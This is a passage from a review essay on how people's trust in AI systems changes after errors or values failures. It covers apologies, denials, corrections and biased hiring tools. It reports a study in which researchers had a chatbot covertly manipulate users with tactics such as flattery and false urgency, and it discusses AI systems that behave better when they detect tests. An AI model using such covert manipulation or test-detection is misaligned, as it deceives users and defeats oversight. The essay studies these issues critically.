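The lending game also gives some evidence against the idea that values failures reduce trust more than ability failures do. In an online study with only human partners, Alarcon found that incompetent play reduced all the ratings and the amount of money people lent more than selfish or dishonest play did. One likely reason is that the game rewards skill at collecting boxes. Some participants may also have missed the selfishness because they forgot that red boxes benefited only the partner. Alarcon suspected this and added a reminder to later studies.

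### Judging by outcomes or by intentions

The best-known claim that people judge machines differently comes from Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*. They gave 5,904 people in the United States short written scenarios about matters such as car accidents, biased hiring and plagiarism. They randomly assigned people to read that either a human or a machine had performed the action, and in many scenarios asked how harmful, intentional and morally wrong it was. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

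Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes a simple statistical model in which the perceived wrongness of a machine's act rises mainly with perceived harm, while that of a human's act depends on harm multiplied by intention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an act scores 0.8 out of 1 for harm. If a human did it almost by accident, with an intention score of 0.1, the product is 0.08. If the human did it on purpose, with a score of 0.9, the product is 0.72. People would judge a machine mainly on the 0.8 for harm. The real model has other terms, but this difference is why it predicts that people will forgive a human's accident and not a machine's.

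Hidalgo and colleagues also found that people tend to attribute either a lot of intention or very little to humans, and a moderate amount to machines. When a falling tree caused a car accident, for example, participants saw more intention in a self-driving car than in a human driver. When a hiring decision was unfair, they judged a human more harshly than a machine, mostly because they thought the human had meant it.

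The same explosion happened in both missions, but the guide's explanation mattered as much for the robot as for the human, so people did not judge the robot only by the outcome. This result may still be compatible with that of Hidalgo and colleagues, because the researchers asked different questions. Hidalgo and colleagues asked how wrong an action was, while Kox and colleagues asked whether the guide was competent, honest and likely to act in the student's interest. A student may consider the explosion equally bad in both missions and still trust the guide that chose speed less, because she concludes that only that guide would knowingly endanger her again.

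Another possible reason is that the robot guide spoke in the first person and gave reasons for what it did, as a human would. *Why people judge humans differently from machines?*, by Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, starts from the idea that people picture human and machine minds differently, and so should treat a human-like robot more as they treat a person. Chatbots also talk about themselves and give reasons, so on this view users would care more about a chatbot's apparent motives than the slogan about outcomes implies. This is a guess, because none of these experiments used a current chatbot.

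One advantage of written scenarios over the simulated mission is that they resemble how most people learn of an AI company's failures, through stories in the news or on social media. Hidalgo and colleagues point out that people will often encounter robots this way too. A newspaper reader may react mainly to the harm, while a customer may react mainly to what the explanation implies about her next use of the product.

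### The incentive to call a choice an error

The students had only the guide's explanation of what caused the explosion, and it made a large difference to their ratings. After the error explanation, the guide scored 1.1 points higher for benevolence, 0.6 higher for integrity and even 0.2 higher for ability than after the choice explanation. A developer whose system has made a choice that users would reject can therefore expect to keep more of their trust by calling it an error.

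Explaining that a failure was a choice may even make an AI seem less benevolent than saying nothing would. The guide's benevolence rating was 3.2 after the explosion and fell to 2.7 after it explained its priorities. Confirming this would require an experiment with a group that heard no explanation. But if people take an unexplained failure as a sign of poor ability, as these students did, a developer with something to hide can leave that belief uncorrected.

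The description also affects what users do next. Suppose the booking assistant recommended a worse flight because the company earned a commission on it, and the company blames a bug in its ranking of flights. The traveller will expect a software update to solve the problem. If the company fixes a minor bug and keeps the commission, she will keep trusting the assistant to look after her interests and keep getting worse flights. If she had known about the commission, she could have compared prices elsewhere or used another service.

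Blaming a component may be especially effective. The students' comments about the sensor suggest that people can treat part of a system as separate from the system itself, and a company that blames a server or a faulty setting invites its users to do the same. Such explanations are often true, which makes it harder for outsiders to recognise false ones.

Several things weaken the incentive to explain a deliberate choice as an error. Alarcon's online study suggests that where skill matters most, a partner can lose more business by looking incompetent than by looking selfish. A company that sells medical software might not want to tell hospitals that its product makes errors. An error explanation also becomes less believable if the same thing happens again after the supposed repair. And if documents or former employees show that the choice was deliberate, the company will have to answer for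 a false statement as well as the choice.

A developer can give a misleading explanation without lying. If training has given a model a priority that nobody chose, the developer could defensibly say either "the model made an error" or "we rewarded the wrong thing", and it has a reason to prefer the first. Early in an investigation, it may not know the cause. Its explanation can also change as evidence comes in, as Anthropic's did for its 2026 security incidents.

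A test can sometimes show which of the two explanations is right. If the guide's sensor caused the accident, a better sensor should have led the guide to choose another route, but if the guide put speed first, it might have taken the same route even with a perfect sensor. The booking company could likewise rerun the traveller's request with the commission removed and see whether the assistant still recommends the same flight. Users can't run such tests because the tests require access to the system and its settings.

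Developers could also state a system's priorities before anything goes wrong. Kox and colleagues expect that students who knew from the start that the guide might put speed before safety would react less strongly to the explosion. They base this on an earlier study of theirs, in which people trusted a guide more, and lost less trust after wrong advice, when it said how certain it was. That study dealt with uncertainty about performance, and nobody has yet shown in this simulation that people are as forgiving when a guide discloses its priorities. Some students might reasonably have refused to follow a guide that told them it would risk their safety to save time.

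## Apologies, denials and corrections after different kinds of failure

A company or chatbot that has failed its users can apologise, deny responsibility or correct the mistake. Experiments on trust between people suggest that the best reply depends on whether the failure looks like incompetence or dishonesty. Kim and colleagues ran two of these experiments in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, and other researchers later adapted the design for a robot.

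### An accusation against a job applicant

In the first experiment, 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which a recruiter confronted the applicant with a rumour from her last job, that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Half the students heard that she had not known the tax rules, and half that she had done it on purpose. In some versions the applicant took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again; in others she denied the charge and blamed office politics.

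When the applicant was accused of dishonesty, students who heard her deny it rated her integrity higher, were more willing to hire her and would have given her more responsibility than those who heard her apologize. An apology generally worked better when she was accused of ignorance. Neither reply seems to have restored trust completely. Kim and colleagues inferred this from a pilot study in which 71 other students rated the applicant before and after the accusation.

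Their explanation is that an apology confirms guilt but also signals an intention to do better. People give more weight to the intention when the charge is ignorance, but more to the admission when the charge is dishonesty, because they treat a single dishonest act as proof of character.

Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) argue in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that refusing to comment on an alleged lie leaves the suspicion of guilt in place, while refusing to comment on an alleged mistake shows no intention to improve. Two laboratory studies with participants from two countries supported this argument.

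### When evidence contradicts the reply

In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling on the applicant by the state accountancy board. If the board found her guilty, students trusted her less when she had denied the charge than when she had apologised, but if it cleared her, they trusted her less when she had apologised.

Kim and colleagues found almost no difference on most measures, including perceived integrity, between guilty applicants who falsely denied dishonesty and those who admitted it. In their regression for perceived integrity, choosing the better reply for the charge, which for dishonesty was denial, had a standardised coefficient of 0.32. Choosing the reply that matched the evidence had a coefficient of 0.27. A guilty applicant who denied dishonesty therefore gained from the first effect and lost a similar amount from the second. For hiring, the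 coefficients were 0.10 and 0.30, so the false denial hurt her more.

The wording of the ruling may have helped the applicants who lied. The board reported "evidence of malfeasance" and violations of two tax codes but did not say what the applicant had intended, so a charitable student could still have believed it was an honest mistake. Kim and colleagues call it irrational to treat false denials so leniently, and suggest that managers should deliberately reduce their trust in people who have lied.

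### A robot that breaks its promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, had 82 people play a shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Echo promised not to freeze the player's spaceship and then froze it in the next round. It exclaimed to half the players that it had hit the wrong button and gloated to the other half, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

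In the following round, the players could freeze Echo's ship in return. Freezing was mostly a way to take revenge, because it earned them 58 points on average, compared with 90 for the alternative. When Echo gloated and then denied everything, 60% of players took revenge. The share was 30% when it gloated and then apologised, 29% when it claimed a mistake but denied pressing the button, and 14% when it apologised for a mistake. By the players' next chance to retaliate, whether Echo had gloated or claimed a mistake no longer made a significant difference.

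The players' trust ratings after the game were closer to the human results. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave Echo 3.5 when it had apologised for a mistake and 2.7 when it had denied one. When it had gloated, they trusted it slightly more after a denial than after an apology, though that difference could be due to chance. Sebo and colleagues suggest that the players retaliated in the heat of the moment and had calmed down by the time they filled in the questionnaire.

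### Why the results conflict

A denial works differently when the listener has seen the act. Kim and colleagues' students had only hearsay to go on, so they could give the applicant the benefit of the doubt after a denial, whereas Echo's opponents had watched their own ships freeze. Even so, players who had heard Echo gloat agreed more strongly that it had lied to them after an apology (6.5 out of 7) than after a denial (5.1). The apology may have reminded them of the broken promise, since Echo said, "I promised I wouldn't, and I did."

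In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) describe the evidence on apologies by robots as mixed. In their own experiment, participants saw an AI mislabel familiar shapes or animals, and denial was the least effective of the four messages that followed. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues, who found that denial was a worse reply than apology to a charge of incompetence. Findings disagree about values failures, for which there is much less evidence on machines.

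Results may also differ because some machines seem more human than others. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which human-like agents regained more trust by taking the blame for a mistake, while machine-like agents did better by blaming something outside themselves. But it also cites a study in which a robot kept more trust by admitting that one of its own modules had failed than by shifting the blame.

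Participants may not see the failure as the experimenters intended either. An online experiment by Zhang (2021), with 743 observations, suggests that people distinguish less clearly between incompetence and dishonesty when they judge robots. Someone who thinks Echo's gloating is a programming fault might accept an apology that she would reject from a human cheat.

An experiment that measures trust with one overall score can hide differences between ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity, such as the difference between benevolence and ability after the guide in the explosion study blamed its sensor. Esterwood and Robert (2021) expected different repairs to affect these three ratings differently, because earlier robot studies had found that they did not move together.

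### How a chatbot should apologise

Current chatbots apologise readily and can vary the wording to suit the mistake. Ashktorab and colleagues tested three styles of apology with 162 people recruited online. The rote apology was only "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added the cause of the mistake, and the empathic one acknowledged how the mistake might have affected the user. Participants read scripted conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user named Alice, and repeatedly chose between two apologies, each followed by the same correction.

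In one conversation, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a restaurant booking because of a time zone mix-up. Participants liked the explanatory apology best, then the empathic one, then the rote one. In another, it invented an academic reference, and no style had a statistically clear advantage. In the last, Alice said she liked solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. She asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. Participants preferred the empathic apology, and the explanatory one did no better than a plain "I'm sorry".

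In its explanatory apology for the biased advice, the chatbot said its assumption reflected stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. Across all the conversations, about 12% of those who rejected an explanatory apology said that it made excuses or shifted the blame. Some participants found the empathetic apologies patronising or fake. Many who chose the rote apology liked that it was short.

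Participants disagreed about how bad the biased advice was. In their written comments, 40% treated it as a minor error and 19% as a major one. After the biased advice, they were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer than after the wrong booking time, but no less willing than after the invented reference. The study doesn't show whether any apology restored trust, because every conversation included an apology and the study measured only which apology people preferred.

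Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, included a group that received no repair. Their 357 participants dealt with a customer service chatbot for a simulated online shop, which misunderstood a request or failed to understand it at all. Three repairs raised trust compared with no repair: an apology, an explanation of why the chatbot had responded as it did, and a display of options that would have led to a different response. Asking the customer questions did not help. There was no significant difference overall between human-like repairs, such as apologising, and system-like ones, such as explaining. For misunderstandings like these, a company's chatbot may not need to apologise if it can explain the problem instead.

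However a chatbot words its apology, it cannot make sure the mistake doesn't happen again. Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of a full apology, including accepting responsibility, having the standing to accept it and committing to reform. A chatbot can produce words for all of these, but an apology in one conversation does not change the underlying model, which only the developer can do. Many users seem to understand this. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked how far chatbots are responsible for their actions, about 31% of participants pointed to the people who build or use them.

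### Who corrects the mistake

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested whether it matters who delivers a correction. The 120 participants chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and shared its tastes in food. Drew then made a false claim about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, one group read a correction on a webpage, another received it from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the rest received it from Drew.

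All three corrections worked about equally well, reducing belief in the false claim by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a 7-point scale. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it had corrected itself and 4.8 when another source had corrected it. They also rated its expertise higher when it had corrected itself. Judging from the reported tests, the analysis covered about 102 people, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

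Sen and Lee's design can't establish their conclusion that Drew could correct itself without damaging its credibility. They didn't measure Drew's credibility before the mistake, and no group went without a correction. Drew may have lost trust in every group but lost less when it corrected itself. That would fit the timetable study, where people trusted a human adviser less after seeing him make a mistake, even if he put it right.

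The comments help explain the gap. People who saw Drew correct itself often called it honest, or thought it had made the claim in good faith and was learning from the mistake. One participant who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry suspected that Drew was "being super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". That participant had seen one wrong statement about health and took it for a values failure, partly because Drew had been so warm beforehand.

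Participants who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more when Drew corrected itself, but not when another source corrected it. This is a correlation within a group of about 34 people, and more open people may have other traits that make them easier to persuade. Sen and Lee recommend building rapport partly because it could make later corrections more effective. Rapport could also make a chatbot's false claims more persuasive, so the advice is safe only if the chatbot usually detects its own mistakes. In the experiment, the researchers knew which claim was false and had Drew correct it.

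### Announcing an improvement and showing one

Announcing a fix can restore trust even if nothing has been fixed. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, 300 people watched a simulated AI identify 30 shapes or animals and judged whether each answer was right. Half of the pictures were familiar, such as a triangle or a cat, and the rest were invented shapes or obscure animals that participants could not identify themselves. The AI was right about eight of the first ten pictures, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten.

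Before the last ten, four groups of participants each saw a different message, in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. A fifth group saw no message. Trust had dropped by about 0.7 points on a 7-point scale during the bad run. At the end, people who had read about the update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than those who had seen no message, and more than participants had trusted it at the start. The promise had little effect. The apology led to significantly more trust only when compared with the denial, by about 0.6 points.

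The supposed update was only a message and a six-second pause. The AI improved equally in every group, and the groups differed only in the message they had read. The result therefore doesn't support the claim Sen and Lee cite it for, that a system regains trust by showing that it has improved. The experiment is also from 2024 and used a scripted classifier, so it can't show how users of current chatbots would react to the same announcement.

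One participant wrote that, after the update, they were "no longer as suspicious of it intentionally providing incorrect answers". A claim about a technical fix can evidently reassure people about a system's intentions as well as its skill, so an update notice gives developers another way to pass off a deliberate choice as an error.

People do use evidence of improvement when they can find it. In Pareek and colleagues' study, participants were more likely to accept the AI's answer about an unfamiliar picture if it had just got a familiar one right. A user could test a chatbot on a subject she knows before trusting it on one she doesn't. The method fails if the chatbot is much better at one subject than the other.

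Apologies and other verbal responses probably lose their effect if the failures continue. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated violations. This seems reasonable, since a system that fails again has broken any promise it made after the previous failure.

### Evidence of change after a values failure

After a reliability failure, a developer can show that the system now gets more answers right. After a values failure, good behaviour is weaker evidence that the problem is fixed, because dishonest people also behave honestly when someone is watching. The same problem arises with an AI system if it can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves better during the test.

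In the earlier example with invented numbers, one proven case of cheating raised the traveller's estimate that her booking assistant was dishonest to about 92%. Suppose an auditor then checks 50 bookings and finds no cheating. If the assistant could not tell that the bookings would be checked, a dishonest one that cheats on 10% of bookings would have had about a 0.5% chance of passing, so her estimate should fall to about 6%. But if a dishonest assistant could detect the audit and would behave honestly during it, it would pass as easily as an honest one, and her estimate should stay at about 92%.

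The most useful evidence therefore comes from ordinary use, particularly from cases where misconduct would have been profitable. An independent auditor could sample past bookings for which a worse flight carried a commission. Such audits may, however, expose customers' private conversations, and they need large samples if the misconduct is rare. An assistant that cheats on one booking in a hundred would have about a 61% chance of passing a check of 50 bookings.

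A developer can also remove the reason for the misconduct. If the company ends its commission contracts and lets an outsider confirm it, the traveller has grounds for trust that don't depend on how the assistant behaves under observation. This works less well when training has given a model a priority that nobody intended, since there is no contract to cancel. The developer would have to find what in the training produced it, change that part of the training, and show that the behaviour also changes in situations the model has no reason to recognise as tests.

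Compensation may help too. Sebo and colleagues cite research on people in which apologies had more positive effects when they came with larger amends. Refunding the traveller's fare would cost the company money, unlike an apology, which is almost free. But a refund would still show only that the company regrets this case or the publicity it received.

Independent evidence can greatly increase trust, at least between people. All of Kim and colleagues' measures of trust rose strongly when the accountancy board cleared the applicant. The ruling showed that she had never committed the offence, and proof of innocence is easier to accept than proof that an offender has reformed.

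### When a denial or an excuse is acceptable

Companies that took some of these results as advice would end up lying. A company accused of dishonesty might do best to deny it, and one whose system made an objectionable choice might do best to announce a software update. Sebo and colleagues warn against this because a robot that presents a lapse of integrity as a mistake misleads people about its capabilities and intentions. They add that people whose denials are exposed are trusted less than if they had apologized. Kim and colleagues' results support that last point less firmly than Sebo and colleagues suggest, because a false denial of dishonesty did little harm to the guilty applicant on most measures.

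The case against false denials therefore has to rest on users' need for a true account when they decide whether to keep relying on the system, not on the liar getting caught and punished. A denial or an explanation that blames an outside cause is acceptable only if it is true, whatever its effect on trust. If a faulty server caused the bad answers, the developer should say so, even though this makes its model look better.

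An excuse can also mislead while being literally true. When a chatbot suggested nursing to Alice, its output cited stereotypes in its training data as the reason. Those stereotypes may well have been the cause, but a developer chose the data and decided how to train the model on it. An honest explanation would include those decisions. The same standard applies when companies explain their chatbots' failures, as they did in 2025 after Anthropic's Claude gave degraded answers and xAI's Grok made antisemitic posts.

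Apologies also have to be true. A chatbot that says sorry whenever a user objects will sometimes apologise for a correct answer, and the user may then drop a belief she should have kept. A developer that apologises for a "mistake" when the system did what it was designed to do has given a false explanation. A developer that doesn't yet know the cause can say so, describe what users experienced and give a date for its next report, without denying anything it may later have to admit.

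## A biased hiring tool and a manipulative adviser

An AI system can work as designed and still act on priorities that its users reject. Researchers have studied how people react to two such systems, a tool that favours men when screening job applicants and a chatbot that gives people advice while secretly trying to change their beliefs. People judged the hiring tool less harshly than a human who did the same thing, but they judged the chatbot severely once labels on its replies exposed its tactics.

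### Shortlists of men

A German online experiment from 2022 compared a biased hiring tool with an equally biased human. The 121 participants, nearly all psychology students, played a manager hiring trainees for an insurance company whose three stated goals included diversity. In each of 12 rounds, they received a shortlist of six to eight applicants, with photographs, grades and work experience, and decided whether to accept it. About half believed a colleague had drawn up the shortlists, and the rest believed an automated system had.

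In rounds five to eight, the shortlists were mostly men, although about half the applicants were women. A message before round nine contained an admission of this, an apology and a claim that the problem was solved, but no explanation of what had caused it or how it had been fixed.

At the start, participants trusted the colleague more than the system. They thought the system was less able to pick good applicants but more likely to be unbiased and objective, which was how the experiment measured integrity. The lopsided shortlists lowered trust in both, but trust in the system fell less and recovered less after the apology.

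The system may have lost less overall trust and perceived ability than the colleague because it had less to lose. That doesn't explain the result for integrity, where the system started higher than the colleague and still lost less. Many participants apparently still thought the system was impartial even when they saw its lists of men.

Their decisions hardly differed, though. They accepted 73% of the colleague's shortlists in the first four rounds, 27% in the biased rounds and 73% in the last four. For the system, the figures were 69%, 28% and 69%. Participants could see the applicants' photographs and look up how many women had applied, so they could reject a bad shortlist whatever they thought of its source. A busy manager who never looks at the full applicant pool would have to rely much more on her trust in the tool.

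The experiment can't show how much the apology helped. Every participant received it, and the shortlists improved at the same time, so some or all of the recovery may have come from seeing women on the lists again.

The researchers had also warned about half the participants beforehand that the colleague or system could make errors. When the system proved biased, trust in it seemed to fall further among those who had been warned, and then to recover more, although the researchers had expected the warning to reduce the loss of trust. This result is fragile, because it mostly disappeared when the researchers put back 77 people they had excluded, most of whom had misremembered the warning or whether a human or a machine was advising them.

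### Less anger at an algorithm

People may be more lenient with a machine because it doesn't seem prejudiced against women. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this idea in eight studies in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022). In one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its selection process gave them low ratings. The ratings came from a human resources specialist in half the stories and from a self-learning algorithm in the other half.

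On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 when the human was responsible and 61 when the algorithm was. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. Participants also thought the human was more prejudiced (75 against 59). The gap in outrage disappeared once the analysis accounted for perceived prejudice, meaning that participants who saw the same amount of prejudice were about equally angry whether a human or an algorithm had discriminated.

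But participants didn't regard the algorithm as free of motives, since 59 is above the middle of the scale. The effect on outrage is also modest. It wasn't statistically significant in the first 240 people, and the researchers then enlarged the sample, as they openly reported. Five further studies of discrimination by race, age or gender found differences of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest difference came from the largest study, of 1,503 people in the United Kingdom.

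The first of these studies measured perceived prejudice but didn't vary it, so it can't prove that a missing motive reduces anger. Another of the eight provides stronger evidence because it varied who had made the algorithm. Participants were more outraged when its programmers were men at a company known for sexism. People can evidently attribute a machine's behaviour to the motives of the people who built it.

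Ignorance of how algorithms work doesn't seem to explain the leniency either. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew most about AI distinguished most between the algorithm and the human. They may have known that a program can learn from old hiring records to rate women lower without anyone intending it. Even if that explains the bias, somebody still chose the records and put the program to use.

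The company may not benefit from this leniency. In Bigman and colleagues' third study, participants rated their outrage at the company before and after learning of the discrimination. Beforehand, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm (24) than at one that used a human (11). Learning of the discrimination increased outrage less in the algorithm's case, but the final scores were 65 for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the one with the human, a difference that could be due to chance.

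When participants in the next study compared two such companies, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60 on a scale of blame, punishment and anger). They also gave it less credit when its hiring favoured women. In the last study, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm. This benefits the company, largely regardless of whether it treated applicants fairly.

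Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson reported the reverse at a conference in 2022, in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. The leniency may therefore depend on details of the story that people read, and a developer would be unwise to count on it.

Outrage also differs from distrust. A manager may feel no anger at a program that marks women down but still refuse to use it to screen another job application.

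### A tool that contradicts company policy

A hiring tool can lose people's trust without seeming prejudiced if its recommendation breaks a promise its owner made. Ghasemaghaei (2026), in *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, showed 349 employees a hiring decision in which an AI system's recommendation could conflict with the organisation's stated policy. The conflict made people feel that the organisation had broken its "psychological contract", the unwritten commitments that employees believe their employer has made to them. This feeling was associated with lower trust in the AI's integrity and less reliance on its recommendation.

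The organisation had made the promise, yet trust in the AI suffered. People apparently judge a tool by its owner's promises. They could also be misjudging it, because a recommendation that departs from policy may come from a software fault. In that case, a reliability failure has damaged trust in the tool's integrity.

Some of the stated policies prioritized performance and others prioritized diversity. In an analysis added after the main one, the backlash was stronger when the policy was more explicitly about values. The feeling of a broken contract also did more damage among people who found the AI more transparent. Perhaps they found it harder to blame the conflict on an unknown quirk of the system, though the study did not establish this.

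The German experiment also had a stated diversity goal, and participants lost less trust in the tool than in a human colleague. This is compatible with Ghasemaghaei's finding, because that study compared AI that followed the policy with AI that broke it and did not compare AI with a person. Breaking a policy can reduce trust in a tool and still reduce trust in a colleague more.

### An adviser with a hidden aim

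Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, studied a system that really did work against its users. They asked 488 Americans to get advice from a chatbot on a subject they were unsure about, such as overwork or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on a small Google model, to push each person towards a harmful goal without revealing that it had one. For example, it might steer someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

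Before each reply, the chatbot planned which of 17 tactics to use, if any, and which hidden incentive it would serve. The tactics included false urgency, appeals to authority and flattery. Users may enjoy flattery, as many did with OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. The chatbot backed off when someone resisted and never used the same tactic more than three times, which made the pressure harder to notice.

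To 250 participants, this looked like an ordinary conversation. The other 238 used the researchers' interface, DISARM. After the third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag below it showing the kind of pressure. Participants who clicked the tag saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the incentive behind it.

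Everyone rated a statement on their subject from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. Without flags, their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was steering them, compared with 3.3 points with flags.

People who saw no flags also thought fairly well of the chatbot, rating it 5.0 out of 7 for good intentions and 4.6 for being ethical. They were like the traveller who never learns that her booking assistant earns a commission.

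Those who saw the flags rated it 3.5 for good intentions and 2.8 for being ethical. They also rated it less capable (4.1 against 5.1), though this gap was smaller. This fits the finding in *If Immoral Then Unable* that people who behave badly are judged to be less skilled as well as to have worse character. But advice designed to harm the person who asked for it is also bad advice, so the lower capability rating may have been fair.

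The flags had less effect on what people planned to do than on how ethical they thought the chatbot was. Compared with the other group, their intention to act on at least some of the advice was 0.52 standard deviations lower, while their rating of the chatbot's ethics was 0.85 lower. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that this group sent and found no resistance in about 40% of them. People argued with what the chatbot had said in 28% of the messages and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so they could not just walk away, which was perhaps the most sensible reaction.

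### What the debrief changed

After the first ratings, the researchers told both groups that they had instructed the chatbot to manipulate people, and revealed its hidden incentive. Everyone then rated the advice again, from 1 to 7.

| Rating of the advice | No flags, before debrief | No flags, after debrief | Flags, before debrief | Flags, after debrief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
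| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The people who had seen no flags lost a lot of confidence in the advice, but they still thought better of it than the flagged group did, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. After learning that the chatbot had been trying to harm them, they rated its advice, on average, near the middle of the helpfulness scale.

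They may have judged the advice leniently because it had already persuaded them. Someone who now believes that overwork pays will think advice to work longer hours is sound, wherever it came from. They had also rated the same advice favourably a few minutes earlier and may not have wanted to contradict themselves. Even after the debrief, the two groups had slightly different information, since only one had seen the tactics marked sentence by sentence. The study can't separate these explanations, but each suggests that a company which admits to manipulation only afterwards won't undo all of its influence.

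Kox and colleagues expected that people who knew a guide's priorities in advance would react less strongly when it acted on them. But in Smith and colleagues' study, people who learned of the manipulation earlier ended up with a lower opinion of the advice. The two situations differ in who made the disclosure. Kox and colleagues had in mind a guide that discloses its own priorities, which may make it seem more honest. The DISARM flags exposed a chatbot that was hiding its aims, so the disclosure could not make the chatbot seem more honest.

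The researchers also asked participants about AI assistants in general, before the conversation and again after the debrief. Both groups came to see assistants' advice as less useful than they had before, and assistants as less honest about what they are trying to do. Both also became less comfortable acting on advice without checking it. Participants may have generalized from one bad chatbot to others. But nobody in the study talked to an honest chatbot, so the results don't show how much of the change came from the conversation rather than the debrief about manipulation.

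The groups differed on whether assistants generally have their users' best interests in mind. Agreement fell from 4.61 to 4.18 among people who had seen the flags, and from 4.60 to 4.54 among the others, a change that could be chance. One possible reason is that people without flags learned of the manipulation and the researchers' part in it at the same time, so they could blame the researchers immediately. Those with flags had already spent several minutes watching what looked like a chatbot pursuing its own ends. This is a guess, since the researchers did not ask participants whom they blamed.

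The flags may account for some of these results. A notice that a chatbot could be manipulative encourages people to rate it lower, and no group saw such notices on an honest chatbot. If false flags would lower trust just as much, the interface makes people more suspicious but no better at recognizing manipulation. The flags were also based on unusually good information, since they came from the chatbot's own plans. When Smith and colleagues had another model try to detect the tactics from the text alone, its judgments barely matched those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. Users of commercial chatbots can't yet expect warnings of this quality.

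### Why people excused the tool more than the adviser

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. People were more lenient with the hiring tool than with a human, but they still turned down most of its biased shortlists. Smith and colleagues compared a chatbot whose tactics had been exposed with the same chatbot when they had not. They didn't test a human manipulator, whom people might have judged even more harshly.

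Even so, there are good reasons to expect a stronger reaction to the adviser. The most important is probably its visible motive. Nothing in the German experiment suggested a motive for favouring men, so participants could blame the shortlists on a fault in the data, whereas the DISARM flags named an incentive behind the chatbot's words. Bigman and colleagues' result for the sexist programmers supports this, as people were angrier at a hiring algorithm when its makers gave them reason to suspect prejudice.

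The two systems also harmed different people. A biased shortlist hurts applicants whom the manager will never meet, whereas the chatbot manipulated the person who had confided in it. Benevolence concerns the interests of the person who trusts, so a manager could think that a tool is unfair to women and still believe that it serves her own interests. In the German experiment, benevolence was the only quality for which the loss did not clearly differ between the human and the system.

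People may also have been more likely to see intentions in the chatbot because it talked with them, whereas the hiring tool gave them a list of names and grades. To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. For instance, they could tell some managers that the tool's vendor profits when they hire men, or have the tool explain its choices in conversation.

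### A fair comparison of errors and values failures

None of this shows whether a values failure reduces trust in a chatbot more than an error that does the same damage. Smith and colleagues had no group whose chatbot was honest but wrong, so their participants may have been reacting partly to poor advice. Ashktorab and colleagues included both a wrong booking time and gender-stereotyped career advice, but the two mistakes did different harm. Kox and colleagues held the harm constant but used a scripted guide, and Alarcon and colleagues did the same in the lending game but used a game partner. Someone may already have compared the two kinds of failure with equal harm and a current chatbot.

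Such a study could use the booking assistant, built as a working chatbot, and randomly assign participants to four groups. In three groups, the chatbot would book the wrong flight, and each participant would lose the same amount of real money, say $8 from a bonus. One of these groups would then learn that the chatbot had misread the date, and another that it had favoured an airline that pays commission. Both explanations would have to come from the same source, at the same moment and with equally convincing evidence. The third group would get no explanation, which would show whether either explanation did more harm than giving none. The fourth group would get the right flight.

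People care about the harm a fault could do in future bookings as well as in the current one. Suppose a bad flight costs $80, and the assistant misreads dates in one booking out of 100 but follows the commission in one out of ten. The first fault would cost a regular customer 80 cents per booking on average and the second $8. If she loses far more trust over the commission, she may only be responding to the larger expected loss. The researchers would therefore need to make both faults equally frequent as well as equally harmful, and make sure that participants believed it. Any remaining difference in trust would show that people object to the motive itself.

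Participants should rate ability, benevolence and integrity separately, before and after the bad booking, and then decide with their own money whether to use the assistant again, switch to another or book the flight themselves. In the German experiment, ratings of the human and the system diverged but decisions did not, so a questionnaire alone could mislead. The sample would also have to be large. Bigman and colleagues calculated that a study needs about 800 people, split between two groups, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Four groups would need about twice as many people in total.

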